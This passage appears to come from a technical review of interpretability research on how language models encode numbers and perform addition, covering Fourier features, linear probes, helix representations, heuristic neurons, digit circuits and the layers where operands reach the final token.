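Two years later, the same four researchers, together with Mikhail Belkin, showed that such peaks are weaker evidence than they seem. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, examined the embeddings e(n) of the numbers from 0 to N − 1, where N is 1,000 for Llama 3. The strength of a period T is the squared length of

F(1/T) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πi n/T)

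where the sum runs over all N numbers. A spike is a value that stands out from those at neighbouring frequencies.

They found spikes at 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, including transformers, models with quite different architectures, and older word embeddings such as GloVe. They also found the spikes without any model, by counting how often each number occurs in a body of text and transforming the counts. Presumably this is because people write round numbers such as 50 more often than 49 or 51. An embedding that reflected only how common a number is would therefore have spikes too.

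A more demanding question is whether a linear probe can read the remainder from the embedding. Fu and colleagues prove that a strong signal at period T does not guarantee this. Their proof gives every number a position on a single line:

e(n) = A · (n mod 10) + B · ⌊n/10⌋

In this example, the number n is at position A(n mod 10) + B⌊n/10⌋ on a line, where n mod 10 is the last digit and ⌊n/10⌋ is n divided by 10 and rounded down. With A = 5 and B = 0.03, the number 37 is at 35.09. All numbers below 1,000 that end in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those that end in 8 lie between 40 and 43, so a linear classifier can identify the last digit perfectly. With A = 5 and B = 31, the numbers 27 and 37 are at 97 and 128, and numbers with other endings, such as 31 and 28, lie between them. A linear classifier with ten classes can divide the line into at most ten intervals, and no ten intervals separate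 these numbers by last digit. Its best possible accuracy is about 11%, compared with 10% for guessing. Yet the signal at period 10 is equally strong in both cases, because it depends on the average position of the numbers with each ending, and changing B shifts all ten averages by the same amount.

A probe generally needs the averages for different remainders to be far apart compared with the differences among numbers that share a remainder. The spectrum measures how far apart the averages are, but not whether numbers that share a remainder vary much more in the same directions.

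This happens in networks trained on real text. Fu and colleagues trained several with roughly 300 million parameters or fewer on about 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. They scored their probes with Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A κ of 0% means accuracy at chance level, and 100% means perfect accuracy. For the last digit, the transformer reached a κ of 85%, or about 87% of the numbers right. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, stayed at chance for every remainder, even though its signal at period 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

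The correction applies to the inference from spectrum to function and doesn't affect most of the 2024 findings. Fu and colleagues' probe for the last digit reached 99.4% in GPT-2-XL, a model Zhou and colleagues had studied, and scored at least as high in seven other pretrained models, including DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters. The wave-removal experiments don't depend on the disputed inference either.

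The embeddings of most of these models are better described as containing digits than modular arithmetic. Remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 follow from the last digit, but the remainder after division by 7 depends on the whole number. Accuracy for 7 was at or near chance in every model except DeepSeek-V3, which reached 84%.

### How models learn separable remainders

To find out which properties of the training text matter, Fu and colleagues altered the text in several ways and trained the same transformer on each version. In some versions they changed only the numbers. In others they limited which tokens the model could connect.

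| Training text | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85% |
| At most eight numbers within reach of each other | 77% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72% |
| At most two numbers within reach of each other | 53% |
| No number within reach of another | 45% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 41% |
| Numbers exchanged for sequences from other documents | 29% |
| Each number replaced at random, with overall frequencies unchanged | about 0% |

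The spikes were almost the same in every version. A model apparently needs only the frequencies of the numbers to develop them. Separable remainders require information about where numbers occur, which more than one kind of context provides. A model that never sees two numbers together still gets about halfway to separable remainders, so the surrounding words must help. Seeing other numbers as well makes the remainders considerably more separable.

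The architecture also matters. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, two modern alternatives to the transformer, reached 70 to 80% for the last digit. The LSTM failed with both 12 layers and 4, so its depth wasn't the cause. When Fu and colleagues gave it residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input, as in a transformer, κ rose from chance to 85% for telling odd numbers from even and to 39% for the last digit. They report this as a surprise and do not fully explain it, although the connections did spread the differences among numbers with the same ending much more evenly across directions. The optimizer, which adjusts the weights during training, had a smaller effect that depended on the architecture. Muon, a recent optimizer, did better than the standard AdamW for the transformer (85% against 72%) but slightly worse for Mamba-2.

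A model can also learn remainders from addition alone, without any ordinary text, provided that the numbers are longer than one token. If each token holds three digits, every token of the result has to satisfy

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

where a and b are the corresponding tokens of the operands. The model has to learn a wrap-around at 1,000, and a remainder for 1,000 determines the remainders for 2, 5 and 10. Transformers trained on nine-digit addition reached almost perfect scores for all three with both optimizers. With three-digit addition, where every number and every sum is a single token, nothing ever wraps around. The probes stayed near chance, and the spectrum varied from one training run to the next. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' earlier failure to find Fourier features in a GPT-2-XL trained from scratch, since their sums also fitted into one token.

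The periods come from the way people write numbers. When Fu and colleagues trained models on addition in base 15, remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 became readable, but those for 2 and 10 did not. In base 16, none did. They suggest an explanation based on the Chinese remainder theorem. A remainder for 10 splits into independent remainders for 2 and 5, and one for 15 splits into 3 and 5. Because 16 is a power of 2, a remainder for 16 doesn't split this way, so the model has no smaller problems to learn first.

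It is less clear how much separable remainders help a model calculate. The transformer trained on unaltered text later learned six-digit and nine-digit addition faster than the one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. But the second model had learned nothing sensible about how numbers are used, so it may have been slower for other reasons.

### Value and spelling

A number's digits are also its spelling, so a language model could treat 911 as a quantity or as a string of characters. To find out which, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) used a method from cognitive science in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* They asked six models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral-8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1) to rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similar the two numbers were in each of the one million ordered pairs of integers from 0 to 999. The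 prompt didn't specify what kind of similarity to rate.

They compared the ratings with two measures of distance. Edit distance counts how many characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. The other measure, based on the logarithm, is practically equal to

d = 1 − (smaller number) / (larger number)

Edit distance and numerical distance can rank pairs of numbers in opposite orders. Between 100 and 200, the edit distance is only 1, but the numerical distance is 0.5. Between 199 and 200, the edit distance is 3, the largest possible for three-digit numbers, but the numerical distance is only 0.005.

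On average, numerical distance alone explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Numerical distance fit the ratings better on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one. In GPT-4o, numerical and edit distance were almost equally good predictors (43% and 36%), whereas in Llama 3.1 70B numerical distance was a much better predictor (78% and 11%).

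Small changes in the prompt shifted the balance between numerical distance and edit distance, though both still had an influence. When Marjieh and colleagues wrote the numbers as integers in programming notation, such as int(911), the shares were 65% for numerical distance and 16% for edit distance. When they wrote them as strings, such as str(911), the shares were 41% and 31%.

Marjieh and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the last token of the prompt at layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B. The predictions of a probe trained on numerical distance had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values, and those of a probe trained on edit distance reached 0.65. Each probe's output also correlated with the other measure (0.39 and 0.53), more strongly than the two measures correlate with each other (0.27). The researchers conclude that the model entangles value and spelling. However, the probes predict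 the distance between two numbers just before the model rates their similarity. The results therefore show that both kinds of distance are available during the comparison, but are weaker evidence of how the model stores a single number.

Edit distance also differs from distance on a digit circle. Replacing 1 with either 2 or 6 counts as one edit, although 2 is next to 1 on the circle and 6 is opposite. The ratings show that shared digits lead a model to rate numbers as more similar, but not that the digits are on circles.

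The influence of spelling can lead to wrong decisions. In another experiment, the models had to choose which of two test tubes held a compound at a concentration closer to a target, for example 685 or 791 parts per million for a target of 785. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly chose the number spelled more like the target in 37% of such cases, Llama 3.1 70B in 11% and GPT-4o in 0.02%. With five-digit concentrations, the rates rose to 47%, 19% and 0.4%.

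### Do the encodings compete?

Levy and Geva present their digit encoding as an alternative to an encoding of the number's value, but say it may not be the only encoding in the model. Cacioli calls their result the most serious challenge to the logarithmic scale, but argues that digit structure is real but secondary. However, Cacioli's comparison uses only digit count, and the encoding that explains the most variance may not be the one that most affects the answer.

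The residual stream can hold both encodings, and Mistral-7B is a good example. At the layer where they worked best, Levy and Geva's probes recovered every digit of every test number. In the same model, *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* found that a linear probe explained more than 99.8% of the variance in the logarithms of a set of decimal and scientific numerals. The prompts differed, so the two results don't come from the same vectors, but together they make it hard to argue that the model has only one of the encodings.

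Circular and magnitude encodings can overlap. From 0 to 50, the cosine with period 100 falls steadily from 1 to −1, so over that range it orders numbers by size just as a magnitude direction does. The helix, one proposal for how models add, combines a straight line with several circles. Zhou and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2-XL also suggest that the two encodings coexist, because the model needed long-period waves to get near the answer and short-period ones to get the last digit right. Models may not all depend on circles to the same extent, however. In Gemma 4, Juan and colleagues found that Fourier directions had only a weak causal role.

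The encodings compete in their influence on the answer. A model asked for the closest concentration to 785 needs the difference in size, but the digits 685 shares with 785 bias it toward the wrong answer. Marjieh and colleagues' int and str prompts changed how strongly size and shared digits influenced the model, even though the numbers stayed the same. Similarity ratings alone can't show whether the context changed how the model stored the number or only which part of an unchanged encoding the later layers used.

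## How two numbers are combined into a result

A model that has placed 36 and 59 on circles still has to compute their sum, 95. Attention can copy both operands to the last token, where their vectors add up, but the resulting vector doesn't represent 95. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Adding two vectors of equal length gives a vector that points halfway between them. Here it points to 270°, between the positions of 7 and 8, while the correct last digit, 5, is at 180°.

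Researchers have proposed three accounts of how a model combines two numbers. The model may add the angles that represent them, a method called the Clock. It may rely on many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of answers that fit it. Or it may have separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits.

### Adding angles

Take the point at angle y on a circle of radius 1, with coordinates (cos y, sin y). Rotating the circle by x carries the horizontal unit arrow to (cos x, sin x) and the vertical one to (−sin x, cos x), so the point moves to

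cos y · (cos x, sin x) + sin y · (−sin x, cos x)

The point is now at angle x + y, and its two coordinates give the angle-addition identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 36 + 59 on the circle with period 10, x is 216° and y is 324°:

cos(x + y) = (−0.809)(0.809) − (−0.588)(−0.588) = −1.000

sin(x + y) = (−0.588)(0.809) + (−0.809)(−0.588) = 0.000

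Adding 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10, where each step is 36°, gives 216° + 324° = 540°. This is one full turn plus 180°, so the result lies at 180°, five steps from zero, and the last digit is 5. On the circle with period 100, each step is 3.6°, and the sum is 129.6° + 212.4° = 342°, the position of 95. The method needs no separate step for the carry from 6 + 9, because the second circle uses the whole of each operand.

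The trigonometric identities require products such as cos x cos y, but a neuron in an ordinary MLP receives only a weighted sum of its inputs. The neuron's activation function can produce these products because it is nonlinear. For example, squaring p + q gives p² + 2pq + q², which contains the product pq, and other neurons can cancel the p² and q² terms.

To choose an answer, the model has to compare the result with every candidate c. If c is at angle z, a suitable score is

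cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

which is largest when c is at the position of the sum. Because z never changes for a given token, the unembedding matrix can store cos z and sin z as fixed weights.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this method in a single-layer transformer. They had trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking. The circuit for adding angles had been forming gradually for thousands of passes before the jump.

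The network used five circles, each with a different value of k (14, 35, 41, 42 or 52), and placed the number a at the angle 2πka/113 on each circle. With k = 14, adding 1 moves a number by about 45°, and the positions repeat after 113 steps, or 14 full turns. On any one circle, some wrong answers lie close to the right one, but these differ from circle to circle, so the right answer clearly has the highest total when the scores from all five circles are added.

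The products were visible in the MLP's activations. Along the direction that the output used for the cosine with k = 14, Nanda and colleagues measured

44.6 cos x cos y − 43.6 sin x sin y

The two coefficients are almost equal, as the identity for cos(x + y) requires. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with sines and cosines from just one of the five circles. Removing any one of the five circles from the final scores greatly increased the network's loss, a measure of error, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

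Small networks don't always learn this method, which Nanda and colleagues called Fourier multiplication. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that later work named it the Clock and found that different training settings could produce a qualitatively different mechanism, known as the Pizza. The Pizza starts from the arrow halfway between the two numbers' arrows and doubles its angle. For the last digit of 36 + 59, doubling 270° gives 540°, which is again 180°.

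### The helix in pretrained models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that models trained on general text use the Clock for ordinary addition. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%. They focus most of their detailed analysis on GPT-J, whose simpler MLPs make its neurons easier to interpret.

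They describe the residual stream at a number's token as

h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), … , cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The brackets contain nine values, one for a straight line and two for each of the four circles. C is a fitted matrix that turns these values into a full-length vector. As a grows, its position goes round the circles while moving along the line, which makes the shape a generalised helix. Since these sums go up to 198, the line is needed to tell 95 from 195.

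To find out whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the fitted vector into the model in place of the real one. In the case of 36 + 59, they would run the model on a sum such as 12 + 59, replace the state at the token 12 with the helix formula's vector for 36, and measure how much the score of 95 rose. For comparison, they patched in the actual state for 36, its first nine PCA components, a fit with circles but no line, and a polynomial. They repeated the experiment for five other tasks. The table gives the effect of each substitute at its best layer, as a percentage of the effect of the actual state:

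| Task for GPT-J | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| x, if x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition and subtraction, the helix reproduced the effect of the actual state more closely than PCA did. It also worked for numbers left out of the fitting. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so nine values are not enough to fit arbitrary data. Removing the helix directions from GPT-J's residual stream damaged addition about as much as removing the entire state.

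The helix did worse than PCA on division, multiplication by 1.5 and x − a = 0. The last task only requires GPT-J to repeat a number, so even for repetition the model uses something about the number that the helix leaves out.

The sum's position on the helix appears at the last token. In some layers of GPT-J, the nine-value formula for a + b reproduced the effect of the state better than 27 PCA components did. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the operands' helices to the last token. They say the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the answer. They place the boundary at layer 19 because, from there on, the inputs to the important neurons depend mainly on a + b instead of on a and b separately, and more of each MLP's effect goes directly to the scores instead of through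 later layers.

The method also accounts for the model's typical mistakes. If all four circles count equally, some candidates for 36 + 59 receive these scores:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 4.000 |
| 94 | −1.000 | 0.309 | 0.809 | 0.998 | 1.116 |
| 93 | 1.000 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 0.992 | 1.492 |
| 85 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.809 | 3.809 |

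The two highest-scoring wrong answers, 85 and 105, have the same score. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the final scores also tend to fall as candidates get larger, which would explain why low errors are more common.

One test of whether the circles protect GPT-J from imprecision used a straight line fitted to its vectors for the numbers from 0 to 99. The line fit closely (R² = 0.997), but adding positions along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

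The evidence for the helix is much stronger than the evidence for the Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the operands' helices before the MLPs and the sum's helix after them, but couldn't isolate the step that combines the operands' helices into the sum's. They suspect that the model uses the angle-addition identities. But the Pizza would also end with the sum on the helix, as would neurons that had just learned which pairs of positions lead to which result.

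In Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, the helix for the sum reproduced less of the last token's effect than in the other two. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model may use additional methods because it has gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed from the residual stream. It would be a little surprising if that were the reason, because the identities involve this kind of multiplication.

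### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied individual neurons rather than the shape of the number representation. They gave Llama 3 8B problems with no surrounding text, such as "226 − 68 =", and used only those it solved. They patched neurons one at a time and found that about 200 per layer (1.5%), in sixteen middle and late layers, were enough for good performance. This gave them 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations.

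For each of these neurons, they plotted its activation for every pair of operands and used the logit lens to see which answers it promoted. Most of the neurons fitted one or more of these types:

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Subtractions with results from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | An operand or the result has a certain remainder | Operands with remainder 2 after division by 5 |
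| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits | Results with a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | Both operands are the same | Subtractions with the result 0 |
| Several results | The result belongs to a small set (division only) | Results of 4, 5 or 7 |

Several neurons can together identify a sum that none of them identifies alone. For 36 + 59, one neuron could raise the scores of numbers from 90 to 99, another could raise the scores of multiples of 5, and a third could raise the scores of odd numbers. Each also promotes many wrong answers, but only 95 gets support from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics and conclude that the model neither follows a robust algorithm nor recalls memorised sums.

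To assign the types automatically, they compared all the problems that matched a heuristic with the same number of problems on which the neuron was most active, and required an overlap of at least 60%. For neurons that promote results directly, they also weighted the activation by how much the neuron promoted the correct answer. This classified 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation. But the test is much stricter for some types than for others. Half of all operands are even, so a neuron with random activations would overlap by about 50% with the heuristic for an even operand. It would overlap much less with a heuristic for a narrow range of results, so a match with one of those is far more informative.

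The ablation experiments are stronger evidence because they test what the neurons do. Nikankin and colleagues set all neurons of one type to zero and tested the model on 100 problems that matched the heuristic and 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the matching problems fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it generally fell less on the others. They then chose which neurons to remove separately for each problem. Removing neurons whose heuristics matched the operands or the result lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number whose heuristics didn't match. The same happened in Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

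The problems Llama 3 8B got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average than the problems it got right, so a lack of relevant neurons doesn't explain its mistakes. But on the problems it got wrong, those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer's score, partly because some stay inactive on problems that match their type.

The account doesn't explain how a neuron comes to respond to a property of the result. If a neuron is active whenever the sum is a multiple of 5, then for 36 + 59 its input must combine the two numbers in a way that determines this. Nikankin and colleagues found that neurons in the first layer already add information about single numbers, such as whether a number is greater than 100 or ends in 8, which later neurons could use. They don't show how the later neurons turn features of two operands into a feature of the sum, a step that the Clock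 is meant to explain.

### A circuit for each digit place

Baeumel and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to a calculation at one digit place. In 347 + 231, the units require 7 + 1, the tens 4 + 3 and the hundreds 3 + 2. They grouped 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers by the calculation at one place and gave every neuron a Fisher score, which in its usual form is

F = Σ n_g (m_g − m)² / Σ n_g s_g²

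Here n_g is the number of problems in group g, m_g and s_g² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation in that group, and m is the neuron's overall mean activation. A neuron scores highly for the units if its activation is similar for 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211, which all contain 7 + 1 in the units place, but different for other pairs of units. All neurons scoring above a threshold formed the circuit for that digit place.

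Baeumel and colleagues tested the circuits by replacing a circuit's activations on one sum with its activations on another. For example, if the base sum is 347 + 231 = 578 and the donor is 261 + 512 = 773, patching the units circuit should change the answer to 573. They used 200 pairs of sums and patched Llama 3 8B in layers 15 to 24. The table gives the average changes in probability, in percentage points, and how often the model's answer changed to the intended one.

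| Model | Place | Original answer | Intended answer | Other mixtures of the two results' digits | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Units | −78.9 | +30.9 | +18.2 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | Tens | −57.3 | +22.8 | +8.4 | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | Hundreds | −77.0 | +45.6 | +6.7 | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Units | −36.9 | +23.2 | +6.4 | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B | Tens | −28.7 | +17.7 | +3.4 | 15% |
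| Llama 3 70B | Hundreds | −41.4 | +29.7 | +2.4 | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Units | −86.2 | +27.8 | +23.7 | 44% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Tens | −83.2 | +42.6 | +11.2 | 54% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Hundreds | −77.8 | +37.4 | +6.3 | 51.5% |

The intended answer always gained more than any other mixture of the two results' digits, which supports the claim that each circuit is specific to a digit place. But the gains were smaller than the losses. In Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, another 25 to 35 points went to answers that cannot come from combining the two results' digits, such as 574 in the example. The patches therefore often disrupted the calculation without transferring the donor's digit. The results are also favourable because they use the threshold that worked best for each circuit.

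On average, around 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of the circuits, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Many of these neurons may be irrelevant, because a neuron's activation can vary with a digit without affecting the answer.

Subtraction mostly uses different circuits from addition. Of the 100 highest-scoring neurons for addition at each place, only 9 to 20 were also among the top 100 for subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues similarly found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

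Baeumel and colleagues also examined Gemma 2 9B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. Just before the model wrote the first digit, they found a very large hundreds circuit, a tens circuit that soon shrank, and no units circuit. This is what one would expect if the last digit isn't needed yet.

The main experiments used only sums without carries, in which each digit of the result depends on just two operand digits. This makes the circuits easier to find, but also means that a neuron for results from 500 to 599 looks exactly like one for a hundreds digit of 5. Baeumel and colleagues do not establish how the model combines the digits into the single token 578.

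### Whether the accounts conflict

The titles suggest a disagreement, with trigonometry in one and no algorithm in another. Much of the evidence is nevertheless compatible, because a neuron that reads a position on a circle can behave just like a heuristic neuron. Suppose the activation for a sum n is

max(0, cos(2πn/5) − 0.5)

The cosine is 1 if n is a multiple of 5, 0.309 if it is one away from a multiple of 5, and −0.809 otherwise. The neuron is therefore active only for multiples of 5, including 95. Nikankin and colleagues' procedure would classify it as a modulo heuristic. A neuron that takes its input from the circle with period 100, or from the straight part of the helix, could look like a range heuristic.

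*Arithmetic in the Wild* found that 28 neurons of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of the layer 18 MLP, compute sums. They form a separate cluster for each period, and each neuron helps write the sum to the circle whose period matches that of its own activity. The study also changed the model's answers by moving the coordinates on the circles to those of another sum, but it had to make the circles ten times their normal size, which suggests that later layers also use other information.

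The digit circuits also overlap with the heuristics. Baeumel and colleagues inspected the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each digit place in each of layers 15 to 24 of Llama 3 8B. A neuron for even results belonged to the units circuit, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit. They suggest that heuristic neurons may be parts of digit circuits, but describe the comparison as small and preliminary.

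Both Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, so their findings can be compared within one model. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that about 1% of its neurons were enough to answer 80% of the sums. A formula built from the line and the circles described the inputs to these neurons well enough to preserve about three quarters of their performance. So the same model has a small set of important neurons with simple patterns, and those neurons take a helix as input. The conditions differed, though, as Kantamneni and Tegmark added an instruction and used operands below 100, while Nikankin and colleagues used bare problems with operands up to 300. GPT-J got only 23% of those additions right, and Nikankin and colleagues analysed the ones it solved.

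Most plausibly, the helix describes how the model stores the operands and the sum, the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with them, and the digit circuits group those neurons by the part of the answer they affect. Whether this counts as an algorithm depends partly on how completely the neurons cover the cases. A cluster that responds correctly to every remainder carries out addition on a circle, while one with gaps, which Nikankin and colleagues found for some heuristics, carries out the same procedure unreliably.

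The helix and the modulo heuristics still differ in their periods. The helix has only the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, while the heuristics include divisors such as 7, 8, 11 and 13. Nikankin and colleagues had dropped divisors that no neuron matched, and one of their subtraction neurons promotes multiples of 8. The helix doesn't predict such neurons, though they may be rare or unimportant. The Clock and the digit circuits also differ on carries. Carries are automatic when whole numbers add as angles on the circle with period 100, but they need some extra mechanism when each digit place works separately.

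### Multiplication

None of the three accounts explains multiplication well. Baeumel and colleagues didn't study it. Nikankin and colleagues found heuristic neurons for it. However, Llama 3 8B needed 20 attention heads to reach 90% of the full model's performance on multiplication, but only 6 to reach about 97% on the other three operations, and Nikankin and colleagues don't explain what the additional heads do. In GPT-J, the helix was hardly better than a polynomial for multiplication by 1.5.

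Rotation suits addition because adding 9 always turns the circle by the same angle. Multiplying by 9 multiplies the angle by 9. In 36 × 59, the last digit of the first number, 6, is at 216°. Multiplying that angle by 9 gives 1,944°, which is five full turns plus 144°, the position of 4, and 4 is the last digit of the product, 2,124. But the model would need a different operation on the angle for each last digit of the second number, and the Clock's only operation is rotation.

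*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that a small network trained on modular multiplication uses discrete logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) had reported that such a network uses all frequencies about equally, whereas networks trained on addition use a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* attributes this even spread to applying the wrong transform.

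Remainders after division by 7 show how a network can multiply by adding exponents. The powers of 3 from 3¹ to 3⁶ leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every remainder except 0 has its own exponent. To multiply 2 by 6, the network can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up the remainder for 3⁵, which is 5, the same remainder that 12 leaves. The remainders repeat every six exponents, so the Clock can add the exponents. *The Discrete-Log Clock* arranged the numbers by exponent and found that the network again used only a few frequencies.

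This doesn't carry over directly to the last digit of an ordinary product. The powers of 3 end only in 3, 9, 7 and 1, and no number has powers with all ten endings. A language model also needs the size of the product. Adding the two numbers' positions on a logarithmic scale would give the approximate size, but these experiments don't test whether models use their magnitude encoding this way.

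## Where operands, digits, carries and results appear across the layers

A model adding 36 and 59 has to form the answer at the last token of the prompt, whatever method it uses. Researchers have tried to find the layers at which the operands reach that position, the digits and carries of the sum appear there, and the answer is ready for output.

### From the operands to the result

Stolfo and colleagues traced this route in GPT-J by patching one attention or MLP module at a time as the model answered questions like "How much is 36 plus 59?", with numbers up to 300. Patching had large effects in the first MLP at the operand tokens, in the attention modules at the last token in layers 11 to 18, and in the MLPs at the last token around layer 20.

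Stolfo and colleagues ran a control experiment with equal results, where only components that hold operands should matter. The attention modules kept their effect, which was still largest at layer 13. The effect of the late MLPs fell sharply, and what remained peaked in layers 14 to 18 instead of layers 19 and 20. They conclude that attention brings the operands to the last token and that the MLPs around layers 19 and 20 add the result to the residual stream.

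To compare models, they calculated how much of the total MLP effect comes from the upper half of the layers at the last token:

share = Σ log(1 + effect) over late MLPs at the last token / Σ log(1 + effect) over all MLPs at all positions

| Model and questions | Share, results differ | Share, results equal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
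| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three operands | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three operands, after fine-tuning | 24.7% | 13.6% |

The fine-tuned Pythia model got about 40% of the three-operand questions right. The late MLPs became important only after the model had learned the task, which supports the view that they take part in the calculation.

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether these late MLPs simply prepare any number for output, using questions that require only copying, like "Paul has 5 apples and 8 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" The late MLPs' share was only 8.7% on these questions and 4.2% on factual questions, such as which country Paris is the capital of.

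They also patched each of the 4,096 output coordinates of the layer 19 MLP separately and compared the 400 most influential ones across tasks. Sums written in digits and sums written in words shared half of these coordinates. Sums and copying questions shared 22 to 23%, and sums and factual questions shared 9 to 10%, the overlap expected by chance.

### How late the operands can arrive

A large effect at layer 13 doesn't show that the model needs the operands at that layer. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, looked for the least communication between tokens that Llama 3 8B needs to add three numbers, as in "36 + 59 + 12 =".

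They began by preventing the tokens from exchanging information about the particular problem in the early layers. After the first L layers, they replaced the state at each token with an average:

new state at position t = average of h(t, L) over problems with the same token at position t

For the token 59, this is the average over many problems whose second number is 59. The average reflects that the number is 59 and that the task is to add three numbers, but contains nothing about the 36. Simpler substitutes, such as the original embedding, reduced accuracy to zero, so the early layers must do some general preparation.

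Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, which Mamidanna and colleagues number from 0. The model still answered well when the averages replaced the output of the first 15 layers, but failed when they replaced the output of the first 16. The researchers then let only the last token attend to other tokens, and only in layers 15 and 16, though every token could still attend to the marker at the start of the text. In the remaining 15 layers, the last token could attend only to itself and this marker. This reduced model still solved 99.5% of the three-number sums that the full model solves.

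For two numbers, the equivalent figures were 85% for addition, 99% for subtraction and 71% for multiplication. In Llama 3.1 8B, the reduced model solved only half of the multiplication problems, so multiplication may require other routes.

Very few attention heads do the transfer. Layers 15 and 16 have 64 heads in total, and the reduced model still got 95.5% of the three-number sums right with only the five most important of these. Three of the five each attended to a different operand. When Mamidanna and colleagues stopped the last token of the otherwise intact model from attending to the other tokens in layer 15 alone, performance dropped considerably on every task.

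The reduced model can't compute 36 + 59 at the token 59 and add the 12 later, because that token never receives any information about 36. The full model may still calculate partial sums at earlier tokens, but they aren't necessary.

In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) found the same boundary with different methods. Copying the last token's whole state from one sum to another never transferred the answer at any layer up to 16, and always did from layer 17 on. Removing attention from layer 18 onwards left at least 99.9% of the answers correct, but removing it from layer 17 onwards left almost none correct. Yan numbers the layers from 1, so Yan's layer 17 is Mamidanna and colleagues' layer 16, the last one in which their reduced model needs attention to the operands.

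These experiments establish the latest point at which the operands can arrive, but some information about them probably arrives earlier. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trained probes on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B to distinguish a + b, b + a and a + a, where a is always the larger number. Telling a + b from b + a requires information about which operand is larger. For four-digit numbers, the probes were almost perfect by layer 14.

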